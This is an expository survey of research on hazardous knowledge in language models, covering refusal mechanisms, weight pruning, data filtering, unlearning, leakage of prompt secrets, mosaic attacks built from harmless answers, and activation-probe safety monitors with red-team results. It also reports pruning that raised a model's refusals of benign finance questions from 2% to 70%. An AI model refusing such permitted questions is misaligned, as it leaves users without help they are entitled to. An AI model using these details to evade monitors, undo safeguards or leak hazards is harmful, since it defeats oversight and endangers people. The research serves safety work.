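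Refusal seems to draw on only a small part of what a model represents about right and wrong. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that refusal responds to harm and largely ignores other moral content. Post-training also creates most of the refusal mechanism, which has a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest precursor. An active hazard label without a refusal therefore does not indicate that the safeguard has failed, and is what a well-trained model should produce for a benign question.

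### Pruning the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* that safety training reorganizes a model's weights. This evidence counts against the argument's assumption that refusal training changes little besides the answer. The programme of ICML, a machine-learning conference, lists the study as *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*.

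The researchers looked for weights that a model needs in order to write harmful answers, and set them to zero, which is known as pruning. They scored each weight w by

score(w) = average over harmful answers of w × ∂L/∂w, with L = −log P(answer | request)

L is large when the model assigns an answer a low probability. Setting w to zero changes L by roughly −score(w), so removing a weight with a strongly negative score would make harmful answers less likely. The researchers also scored the weights on ordinary instructions and kept any that were important for those instructions.

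Pruning 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights sharply reduced harmful answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, that is about 40,000 to 80,000 of 8 billion weights. Across five of the attack types the researchers tried, harmfulness scores fell by between 32% and more than 99%, depending on the attack and the model. General abilities stayed largely intact, and removing random weights of similar size from the same parts of the model had almost no effect.

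These weights probably do not store the hazardous facts. Removing weights identified using malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, which involve different facts. The same procedure, applied to trivia questions, could not isolate factual recall, because factual accuracy and the ability to write harmful answers declined together. That test covered only general knowledge, so a narrower body of hazardous facts could still be separable.

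The separation appears mainly in models with safety training. The table shows how much pruning reduced harmfulness after the researchers disabled refusal, when they allowed a loss of at most five percentage points on the trivia questions.

| Model | Reduction in harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 91% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, which had no explicit safety training | 12% |
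| OLMo 3 7B after training on example answers | 39% |
| OLMo 3 7B after further training on preferred and rejected answers | 83% |
| OLMo 3 7B after final reinforcement learning | 73% |

The OLMo rows show one model at successive stages of training. After the model was trained on example answers, pruning mostly made it refuse more, and pruning helped less when refusal was disabled. After the next stage, pruning impaired harmful answers even when the model could not refuse. Orgad and colleagues caution that these stages differ in more than their safety content, so establishing the cause would require a controlled experiment.

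These results complicate the argument from latent activation. Safety training appears to change how a model produces harmful answers as well as when it refuses. To produce a harmful answer, a model needs more than access to the hazardous fact. It also relies on mechanisms that pruning can damage. After pruning, with refusal disabled, the models often wrote repetitive or incoherent text.

But most of the knowledge survived the pruning. Training the pruned models on just 30 harmful examples largely restored their harmful answers, although some had the form of a harmful reply without any usable content. The pruned models could also still explain why a request was harmful, but this is weaker evidence that they kept operational knowledge, since a hazard label and some general reasoning may be enough for an explanation.

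Pruning also raised the Llama model's refusal rate on benign questions about personal finance from 2% to 70%. The two Qwen models rarely refused such questions, but they often apologized before answering.

### Recognizing a hazard and acting on it

A model needs active hazard knowledge to refuse well and to warn people. Claude 3.5 Haiku could not have declined to advertise the mixture of cleaning products without such knowledge, and a model must recognize an overdose to warn the person who took it. This is an objection to the argument from latent activation, in which active hazard knowledge is a defect.

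Orgad and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their pruning experiments, arguing that safety systems need models that understand harm without being able to produce it. Removing a model's ability to detect harmful requests could also damage its other abilities. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found no way to prune this ability without also losing factual accuracy and coherence. They could remove it from Qwen2.5 14B with little effect on other abilities, so the two models seem to organize it differently.

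However, a model that recognizes a hazard may still not warn about it. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave two models 400 short medical cases. Physicians had judged that 144 of them contained a hazard, such as a drug interaction or an overdose. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the 144 (45%), yet a linear probe on its internal states ranked a hazardous case above a benign one 98.2% of the time.

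The researchers' reported gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and behaviour compares two different measures, a ranking score and a detection rate at whatever threshold the model happened to apply. They also scored the answers by keywords for urgency, so a sensible warning in other words could have counted as a miss.

The data may also have made the probe's task easier. A physician wrote half of the cases for the study, and the rest were real patient messages. The physician's cases contained 132 of the 144 hazards, while the real messages contained 188 of the 256 benign cases. A classifier that recognized only where a case came from would therefore score about 83%. The probe did much better than that, so it probably detected something about the hazards too, but part of its success could come from differences in style.

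Basu and colleagues then tried to turn this internal information into correct answers. They ran most of the tests on Qwen and the rest on Steerling-8B, a model built around named medical concepts. The table gives the main results.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Setting hazard concepts to zero in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Setting random concepts to zero in Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
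| Activating hazard-related SAE features in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shifting Qwen's state towards detected hazards, at a layer chosen with the logit lens | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Shifting it strongly in the same way, at the layer where the probe did best | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The best method corrected 24% of the missed hazards. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected five cases, while a shift in a random direction corrected seven. The SAE result is weak evidence about SAEs in general, because the researchers trained theirs only on text from these 400 cases, and about 9% of its features were active on a typical token, far more than an SAE is meant to have.

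Words such as "emergency" and "ambulance" never ranked near the top of the logit lens output, even when Qwen went on to flag the hazard. The hazard was therefore decodable but, by this measure, not verbalizable. The study weakens the assumption that active hazard knowledge will appear in the answer, either as a leak or as a warning, and a missing warning is a failure for users who need it.

### Keeping knowledge out of the weights

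If stored knowledge is the underlying weakness, a developer can try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues did this by filtering text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filtering.

The filter flags any document that contains at least two terms from a technical list. The strictest version deletes every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the main pretraining data and 9% of the data for a shorter final phase. A milder version uses a small classifier to select which flagged documents to delete from the final phase, roughly halving the number removed there. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

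The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice biology test that serves as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version that scores each possible answer separately. The filtered models performed at about chance on the second version and showed no clear loss of general abilities.

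The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times what the post-training safeguards in the comparison could withstand. Circuit breaking is a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal states on harmful material. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it but had no such effect on the filtered models. This would be expected if filtering had left little knowledge to recover.

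Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone supplies. When the prompt contained the abstract of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave broader protection. But none of the defences withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the relevant text could also read it without the model, which limits how much the model helps.

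How long the protection lasts may depend on what researchers measure. *DETER* (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for hazardous knowledge in models of up to about 1 billion parameters. In the largest model, retraining on 0.1 million tokens of medical text undid the effect of filtering. Training against medical text during pretraining, which the study calls suppression, raised the amount needed to 2.09 million tokens. Both figures are far below 300 million, but they come from a different test, which measured how well the model predicted medical text in general. A model could regain that ability before learning many specific facts.

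Filtering can also remove information that people need for safety. A document on how to handle a pathogen is likely to share vocabulary with one on how to misuse it, so a keyword filter may delete both. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, since unwanted material often appears in otherwise useful text. Hazard labels such as "toxic" would be hard to filter out because they appear throughout ordinary text about chlorine, and a model without them would be worse at giving warnings.

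Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model after training. A developer lists the facts to remove in a forget set and trains the model until it no longer produces them. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when this list is incomplete. They took a model that had memorized ten facts about each of 20 fictitious authors and tried to make it forget five of the ten.

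| Facts | Probability of the answer before unlearning | After 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Listed in the forget set | 0.995 | 0.312 |
| About the same authors, but not listed | 0.996 | 0.624 |
| About other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 |

The unlisted facts did become less likely, but by about as much as facts about authors whom nobody had asked the model to forget. The loss was general damage, and forgetting had not spread from one fact to others about the same person. The mathematics of a single training step helps explain this. If η is the step size, g(F) the gradient on the forget set and g(D) the gradient on some other set of facts, then

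change in the error on D ≈ η × g(F) · g(D)

Unlearning one set of facts damages another only to the extent that their gradients point in the same direction. The gradients for two sets of facts about the same author overlapped no more than those for facts about different authors.

A longer forget set can damage knowledge the model should keep. When Kim and colleagues added five facts per author that the model had never learned, the probability of correct answers about other authors fell to 0.412, compared with 0.658 without the added facts. They propose first questioning the model about an entity, then building the forget set from its answers. This would be harder for hazardous knowledge if the model refused those questions.

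These experiments used invented biographies, and hazardous facts may be more closely connected than the facts in those biographies. If the pattern still holds, a forget set that covers one hazardous attribute of a microbe would leave the others in the model, where the microbe's name could activate them. This narrowness could help a developer who wants to remove operational knowledge but keep the hazard label, provided that the forget set lists everything to be removed.

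## Whether unspoken knowledge can be inferred from benign answers

An answer can reveal hazardous knowledge without stating it. A reader might infer some of it from the examples the answer uses, the subjects it omits or its length.

### When an answer leaks information

An answer can leak hidden information only if that information changes how likely the model is to give each possible answer. An observer must also know how to interpret the change.

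Suppose a prompt gives a model a secret animal, either a cat or a dog with equal probability, and asks for a story that doesn't mention it. If the secret is a cat, 60% of the stories take place indoors. If it is a dog, 40% do. A reader who knows these rates and sees an indoor story can calculate

P(cat | indoors) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

One story raises the reader's chance of guessing correctly from 50% to 60%. A reader who goes by the majority of nine independent stories will be right about 73% of the time, and with 101 stories, about 98%. If both secrets led to indoor stories equally often, the setting wouldn't help the reader guess, however many stories they saw. The setting also doesn't help a reader who doesn't know which animal goes with which setting.

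The bare answer "17" does not meet the first condition. A longer answer about chlorine involves more choices, such as whether to mention swimming pools or ventilation, and hazard knowledge could influence any of them.

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, describe the best possible guesser. It first collects answers from the same model under each possible value of the secret and estimates how common each answer is. After seeing answers r₁ to r_k from a model with an unknown secret, it chooses the value b that maximizes

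P(r₁ | b) × P(r₂ | b) × … × P(r_k | b)

The amount leaked also depends on what the observer already knew. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure it as

leakage = p(after) × log [p(after) / p(before)]

where p is the observer's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question, before and after talking to the model. The first factor gives more weight to observers who end up confident. With natural logarithms, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 counts as 1.98, while a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 counts as only 0.02.

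### Secrets in the prompt

Most experiments on this kind of leakage put the secret in the prompt, where researchers can easily change it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave each model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked it for a short story. In a separate conversation, the same model then read two stories written with different secrets and picked the one that matched a given word. Random guessing would be right half the time.

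No story contained its secret word, but the reader picked the right story in 64 to 79% of trials for five of the seven large models. The secret word affected the stories' themes and settings. When it was "violin", for example, one model described a stringed instrument and a bow. In a harder test, the reader had up to 20 attempts to name the word without a list of options. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 14 of 30 trials.

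GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42% and 45%, slightly below chance. A score below 50% can still reveal the secret to an observer who knows to pick the other story. When Holtzman and West told the models to avoid anything associated with the word, six of the seven scored well below chance, with GPT-5.4 at 9%. Opus, whose secret word was "patience", wrote about a man who smashes plates and drives too fast. This fits the earlier finding that telling a model to ignore a concept can itself make the concept readable inside the model. However, the stronger instruction reduced correct guesses of the word itself from 45 to 2 out of 210.

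Short jokes leaked nothing measurable, with scores between 46 and 55%. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words, so the joke could not reveal which of those 11 was the secret. Small models leaked little or nothing even in stories. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters stayed near chance, while the 70-billion-parameter version reached 84%.

The 420 trials per model appear to come from only 15 stories, one for each word, since 15 stories form 105 pairs and the researchers tested each pair in four ways. The trials are therefore not independent, and the reported significance levels overstate the certainty. But leakage recurred with two other sets of words, though it was weaker for randomly chosen common nouns, at 60 to 70% for the four models that had leaked most.

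Fairoze and colleagues measured leakage in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely outcomes. They told eight commercial models to protect a random number, then gave them unrelated, ordinary requests. All eight refused to reveal the number when asked directly. A two-digit number has 100 possible values, so an observer starts with log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits of uncertainty. The researchers trained small language models to predict the number from each target model's answers and calculated how much uncertainty remained.

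| Model | Uncertainty left (bits) | Information revealed (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 6.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.06 | 4.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.94 | 3.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.09 | 3.55 |
| Grok 4 | 5.21 | 1.43 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.52 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.62 | 0.02 |

These are the best results across many combinations of request and prediction method, so a typical answer would reveal much less. Requests for numbers leaked most, and open-ended ones leaked almost nothing. The results for stories and jokes were different, probably because a secret influences choices of its own kind. For example, a secret number affects which numbers a model produces, and a secret word affects where it sets a story.

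Fairoze and colleagues suggest that much of the leakage comes from avoidance. A model that must protect a number tends to produce that number less often than chance, which they measure as

suppression = 1 − (how often the secret appears) / (how often it would appear by chance)

Suppression and leakage had a rank correlation of 0.95 across the eight models, although this mostly reflects the divide between models that leaked and models that barely did. The researchers recovered 64% of the digits from Claude Opus 4.6 when the instruction was long and emphatic, but did no better than chance when it was terse. When the prompt contained several numbers, they could recover only the protected one. People don't normally tell a model to hide the fact that chlorine is toxic, so this mechanism may be absent from benign questions about chlorine. A system prompt that bans a topic could reintroduce it.

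Another test used information closer to ordinary language, such as whether Claude Opus 4.6 had a stored memory of a user's health condition. A classifier trained on the model's routine replies detected 64% of the memories that were present but also falsely reported 32% of those that were absent. With false alarms limited to 2.4%, it detected 14%, compared with 8% for a judge that looked only for the memory in the text. The test covered a single user profile. In a separate experiment, Fairoze and colleagues showed that an attacker who actively manipulates a model can extract a nine-digit secret.

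Some models are better than others at keeping information in the prompt out of their answers. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) tested whether models playing a character could disregard anything the character could not have heard or understood. Open-weight models used such content in most replies. Most of the proprietary models left it out while still using what the character did know. The comparison covers only visible use, so a reply that passes could still contain statistical traces of the kind Fairoze and colleagues measured.

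### Why a procedure is harder to infer than a secret word

A secret in a short prompt is one of few influences on the answer. Holtzman and West suggest that a longer, richer prompt might hide the secret among other influences. A hazardous fact in the weights would first have to become active, and would then be one of many associations that could influence the answer.

The observer in these experiments also chooses from a known list. Fairoze and colleagues drew 1,000 secrets for each test, but there are only 100 two-digit numbers, so the training data must have included nearly every number the observer later had to recognize. Longer secrets were harder to recover. For Claude Opus 4.6, they recovered every two-digit number and 82% of four-digit numbers. For eight-digit numbers, the best result for any model was 41% of the individual digits, where chance is 10%. An eight-digit number contains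 less information than six random letters. Operational knowledge consists of many specifics that must all be right together, so it is far longer than anything in these tests.

It is also harder to learn how answers reflect a fact in a model's weights than how they reflect a number in its prompt. An observer can change the number and see how the answers change, but cannot vary a fact in a commercial model's weights. That would take otherwise similar models with and without the fact, such as the ones O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered and unfiltered data. The observer would also need a list of candidate procedures to compare, and anyone who could write that list would already know much of what they were trying to infer.

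These obstacles are much smaller for a hazard label. Whether a substance is dangerous is close to a yes-or-no question, so a slight change in an answer could reveal the label.

### When a model has to answer as if it didn't know

Stored knowledge can influence answers that are supposed to exclude it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, asked nine models to forecast events using only information from before 2023. They scored each forecast with

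Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. The models' training data could have included the outcomes of 201 questions, but the other 276 were too recent. A model that truly set its knowledge aside should do equally well on both groups. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between them and left 52%.

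The recent questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on events from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data extended past those events, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended before them, scored 0.204. The difference probably came from stored knowledge, because GPT-5.1 did slightly better on events that neither model could have known about.

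The models' written reasoning gave little sign of this influence. Among models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of the reasoning texts contained no reference to later events, yet these models had a larger remaining gap than the others (0.097 compared with 0.067). However, the stored fact in this experiment was the answer to the question, whereas chlorine's toxicity has no bearing on its atomic number.

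Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, extended the test to known hazards. In this October 2026 study, five models from two providers played people who knew little about a subject and rated items from 1 to 7. One question was how safe a household chemical is to use around the home. The prompt stated that the person had never heard of the item. For each of 178 obscure but real items, the researchers invented a similar-looking name that none of the models claimed to recognize. They then calculated

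difference = average rating of the real item − average rating of its invented twin

If the models' knowledge did not affect their answers, the difference should be near zero. The table lists items with favourable documented facts separately from those with unfavourable ones, and gives 95% intervals in brackets.

| Items | Favourable facts | Unfavourable facts |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.324 (+0.243 to +0.407) | +0.077 (−0.057 to +0.204) |
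| Household chemicals | +0.285 (+0.102 to +0.512) | −0.565 (−0.956 to −0.247) |
| Food additives | +0.505 (+0.323 to +0.682) | −0.153 (−0.463 to +0.136) |
| Skincare | +0.315 (+0.060 to +0.556) | +0.162 (−0.080 to +0.388) |
| Supplements | +0.328 (+0.143 to +0.522) | +0.184 (+0.036 to +0.346) |
| Brands | +0.505 (+0.306 to +0.715) | +0.631 (+0.410 to +0.853) |
| Civic organizations | +0.052 (+0.019 to +0.092) | +0.244 (+0.076 to +0.449) |

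Lee and colleagues put 96 direct questions to each of two models, and the simulated people never claimed to know a real item. Their ratings still differed between real and invented items. Household chemicals with a documented hazard scored about half a point lower than their invented counterparts. For comparison, simulated experts who were free to use their knowledge rated favourable items at least 2.8 points above unfavourable ones.

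The main planned result is +0.324 for favourable items, and the hazard result is exploratory. Lee and colleagues noticed that the unfavourable items averaged close to zero, then looked for groups that might be cancelling each other out. For household chemicals and food additives, where the question was directly about the documented problem, the difference was −0.359 (−0.613 to −0.125). For brands and civic organizations, where the question was about something less direct, such as willingness to buy, the difference was +0.438 (+0.285 to +0.599). The results for individual domains are also exploratory, with 10 to 16 pairs each. The interval for food additives includes zero, so the evidence on hazards comes mainly from the household chemicals.

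The names may explain part of the difference. When the models rated items without playing a character, they rated the invented twins of favourable items 0.791 points higher than the invented twins of unfavourable items. No facts exist about either kind of twin, so the models must have been responding to how the names looked. A person who had never heard of a chemical might also judge it by its name, but the study did not include human raters.

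Even if stored knowledge caused the whole effect, an observer could infer little from a single rating. For favourable items, the real item was rated above its twin only 17.6 percentage points more often than below it. An observer would need many ratings and a well-matched twin, and would learn at most whether a chemical is more or less dangerous. The household-chemical question was also about safety, so hazard knowledge could affect the answer directly.

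### Hazardous detail nobody asked for

A model can also state hazardous details that the request did not call for, so the reader does not have to infer them. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models for unsafe answers on 115 tasks, each written in benign, dual-use and malicious versions. A language model scored unsafe answers 0 and safe answers up to 1, depending on how helpful they were.

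Answers to the dual-use versions averaged 0.48. Taking the lower of the benign and dual-use scores for each task reduced the average only to 0.44, so the benign versions seldom scored lower than the dual-use ones. This suggests that answers to clearly benign requests rarely contained unsafe detail.

Uppaal and colleagues found that general answers to dual-use requests were not reliably safe, because they could still explain useful mechanisms or weak points. Models gave unsafe answers much less often when they recast the request as a safer task and answered that one concretely. Requests for explanations produced consistently safe answers less often than requests for plans and procedures, and dangerous substances were among the subjects that models handled least safely. The researchers judged only the answers, so their results cannot show whether the unsafe details came from knowledge that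 the request had activated unnecessarily.

Training can discourage such details by judging the answer instead of the request. At OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, trained models with

reward = helpfulness × safety

where both scores run from 0 to 1. An answer with seriously dangerous detail earns nothing, however helpful it is. Compared with refusal training in an otherwise identical setup, this method made answers to dual-use requests safer. Safety on benign and malicious requests stayed about the same.

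Models may also repeat or add to harmful material that a user supplies. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,357 harmful texts, each paired with nine ordinary tasks such as translation. They scored how closely each harmful answer followed the supplied text, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).

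| Task | Harmful answers, average across models | How closely they followed the text |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 51% | 4.94 |
| Summarization | 40% | 4.96 |
| Extending the text | 27% | 4.84 |
| Writing on the same topic | 7% | 3.19 |

Most of the harm came from the supplied text. Even when the task was to extend a text, which gives a model room to add what it knows, the harmful answers stayed close to the original. The score used to measure this closeness could miss a single hazardous detail in a long answer that otherwise followed the text. The texts also covered subjects such as violence, hate and self-harm, so the results provide little evidence about technical knowledge of chemicals or microbes.

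Gemini 3 Pro was an exception in a style-writing task that relied mainly on the model's own knowledge. It gave harmful answers in 41% of cases, and these scored only 1.78 for how closely they followed the text. The model seems to have supplied much of the harmful material itself, but only after reading harmful text, and a question about chlorine's atomic number contains none.

### Combining harmless answers

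Several answers can together reveal something that none of them reveals alone. In a town of 12,000 people, knowing someone's birth month leaves about 1,000 candidates. If one resident in 100 lives on that person's street, knowing the street leaves about 10, and knowing their occupation may then identify them. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) studies this "mosaic effect" in AI research assistants, whose separate web searches can together expose private information.

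The same can happen with hazardous knowledge. Glukhov and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Bio and its chemistry counterpart, using two smaller language models as observers and their measure of how much an observer's confidence rises. On the biology questions, the observers gained 0.59 to 0.95 on average by combining answers to innocuous-looking questions, compared with 0.28 to 0.43 from a standard jailbreak. The gain in chemistry was smaller, and for one observer the advantage over the jailbreak could have been due to chance. Choosing the right option in a multiple-choice test is also much easier than assembling a working procedure.

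This risk does not depend on latent activation, because each answer can contain only what its question asked for. Keeping "toxic" inactive while a model answers "17" would therefore not reduce the risk. Glukhov and colleagues also proved that any defence that guarantees a limit on this kind of leakage must make the model less useful, because people need the same information for harmless purposes.

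A monitor has to analyze several conversations together to detect such combinations. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated cyberattacks spread over many user accounts. A monitor that checked one conversation at a time caught these attacks about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds. A monitor that grouped related conversations from different accounts caught the attacks about 30% earlier and added almost no delay to roughly 99% of traffic. Its advantage narrowed when the attacks were hidden among much larger volumes of harmless conversations.

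## How activation probes monitor for hazardous content

A monitor can use a model's activations as well as the text of a conversation. The model computes activations at every token as it reads a request and writes an answer, and a probe can score them with almost no extra compute. Google uses such probes in Gemini, and Anthropic has built them for Claude. Both companies trained their probes to recognize harm in what users ask or what the model writes, rather than hazardous knowledge that stays latent.

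### From activations to a decision

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the design Anthropic developed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For every token, the monitor joins the activations from all of the model's layers into one vector. A linear probe turns the vector at position t into a score z(t), the weighted sum that the sigmoid function would convert into a probability.

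A positive score suggests harm, and a negative score suggests its absence. Results depend on which activations the probe reads. Probes that read fewer layers miss more attacks, and *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from the outputs of the attention and MLP steps than from the residual stream.

Scores for single tokens are noisy, so the monitor averages the latest 16:

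s(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)] / 16

Suppose the word "toxic" scores 8 and the 15 tokens before it score −2 each. The word alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average score across all 16 tokens is −1.375, which gives about 20%.

Cunningham and colleagues use this sliding mean during training. When the monitor is running, they replace it with

new average = γ × latest score + (1 − γ) × previous average

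where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly older tokens lose influence. The monitor then needs to store only one number between tokens, instead of a list of recent scores.

Because the monitor must decide while the model is still writing, it compares the average with a threshold after each token and acts the first time the average crosses it. The score for an exchange (the request and the answer together) is therefore the highest average it reaches. In a two-stage system, crossing the threshold sends the exchange to a slower, more accurate classifier instead of stopping the answer. That classifier contributes to the final decision.

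The probe adds little computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

### Training on whole exchanges

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score every token. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless chemistry before one of them turns harmful. If all tokens counted equally, training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared beginning.

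To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues give more weight to the positions where the probe is most confident of harm:

weight(t) = exp(s(t)/τ) / (sum of exp(s(t′)/τ) over all positions t′)

loss = sum over t of weight(t) × error(t)

The error at each position is the negative log of the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. A low temperature τ puts nearly all the weight on the highest scores, and a high one spreads it evenly. The researchers set τ to 1.

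In an exchange with only two scored positions, the first at −3 and the second at 3, the second gets 99.8% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is 0.06, compared with 1.55 if both positions counted equally, so the probe is barely penalized for treating the opening as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the loss is 3.04, because nearly all the weight falls on the one confident mistake. This weighting suits the monitor because a single score above its threshold triggers it.

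Cunningham and colleagues tested the method on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The probe did worst without smoothing or weighting, better with either one, and best with both. With all layers included, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded.

### Measuring detection

Suppose a monitor gives four harmful exchanges the scores 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, and five harmless ones the scores 0.70, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The score at which it starts flagging exchanges, called the threshold, determines both its true-positive rate (the share of harmful exchanges it flags) and its false-positive rate (the share of harmless ones it flags).

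| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.35 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |

The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it, called the AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful exchange scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Here the harmful exchange scores higher in 18 of the 4 × 5 = 20 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.90, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

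A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly in practice, because the AUROC covers thresholds that no developer would use. Most conversations are harmless, and a false-positive rate of 20% would flag 200,000 of every million harmless ones. Researchers therefore also report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%. He and colleagues add a version of the AUROC that puts the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to low rates.

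### High-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B to recognize high-stakes conversations, in which the model's answers or actions could have serious consequences. The average AUROC was above 0.91 across six datasets that differed from the training data, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe found only 43% of the high-stakes conversations. The best monitor that used a separate language model found 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone if a false alarm directly affected a user.

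GPT-4o wrote the training conversations. The researchers removed ambiguous ones and ones that a simple word-count classifier could sort by a few telltale words. They then compared ways of combining the evidence from different tokens. The most effective on average was an attention probe, which computes

score = sum over t of a(t) × (v · h(t))

where h(t) is the activation at token t. The learned vector v measures how strongly the activation points to high stakes. A second learned vector determines the weights a(t), and so how much each token counts. This was only slightly better than an average in which all tokens counted equally. A probe that read only the last token did poorly, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

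GPT-4o also labelled the test conversations, so the probe may have learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes. Human annotators largely agreed with its labels, which limits this concern. Half of each test set was high-stakes, probably a far larger share than a public chatbot would see. In real traffic, a larger share of flagged conversations would therefore be false alarms, even though this difference doesn't change the true-positive and false-positive rates.

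The probe needed about a millionth as much computation as language-model monitors that performed similarly. McKenzie and colleagues used it as a first stage. They sent the conversations with scores closest to the median, where the probe was least certain, to a language model and averaged the two scores. With one 8-billion-parameter classifier, checking 40% of the conversations this way worked as well as running the classifier on all of them. The combination did not outperform the strongest language model, but came close with a fraction of the computation. Adding as few as 32 labelled conversations from the setting where the probe would be used also improved it noticeably.

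### Anthropic's two-stage system

Anthropic's first system of this kind, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate language models instead of probes to screen the text of requests and answers. These models were trained on examples generated from written rules about what to allow. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the main model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

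Cunningham and colleagues first replaced these classifiers with a single one that judges each answer together with its request. This exchange classifier was harder to defeat but needed 50% more compute. They then put a less compute-intensive text classifier in front of it, and finally used a probe as the first stage instead.

In the final version, a linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, examines the exchange as well. The decision depends on

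final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran this system in shadow deployment, which records decisions on real traffic without enforcing them. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of the total. The second stage therefore cleared more than 99% of the traffic it received.

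The table compares the four versions. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it got harmful detail in answer to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Serious vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
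| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. The evidence that it is also the hardest to defeat is weaker, because it rests on a single vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate, that many attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The test questions and the rewards for red-teamers also changed between some of the rounds.

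The probe did not lower the refusal rate, which was 0.036% in the previous version with two text classifiers and 0.05% with the probe. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of that earlier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

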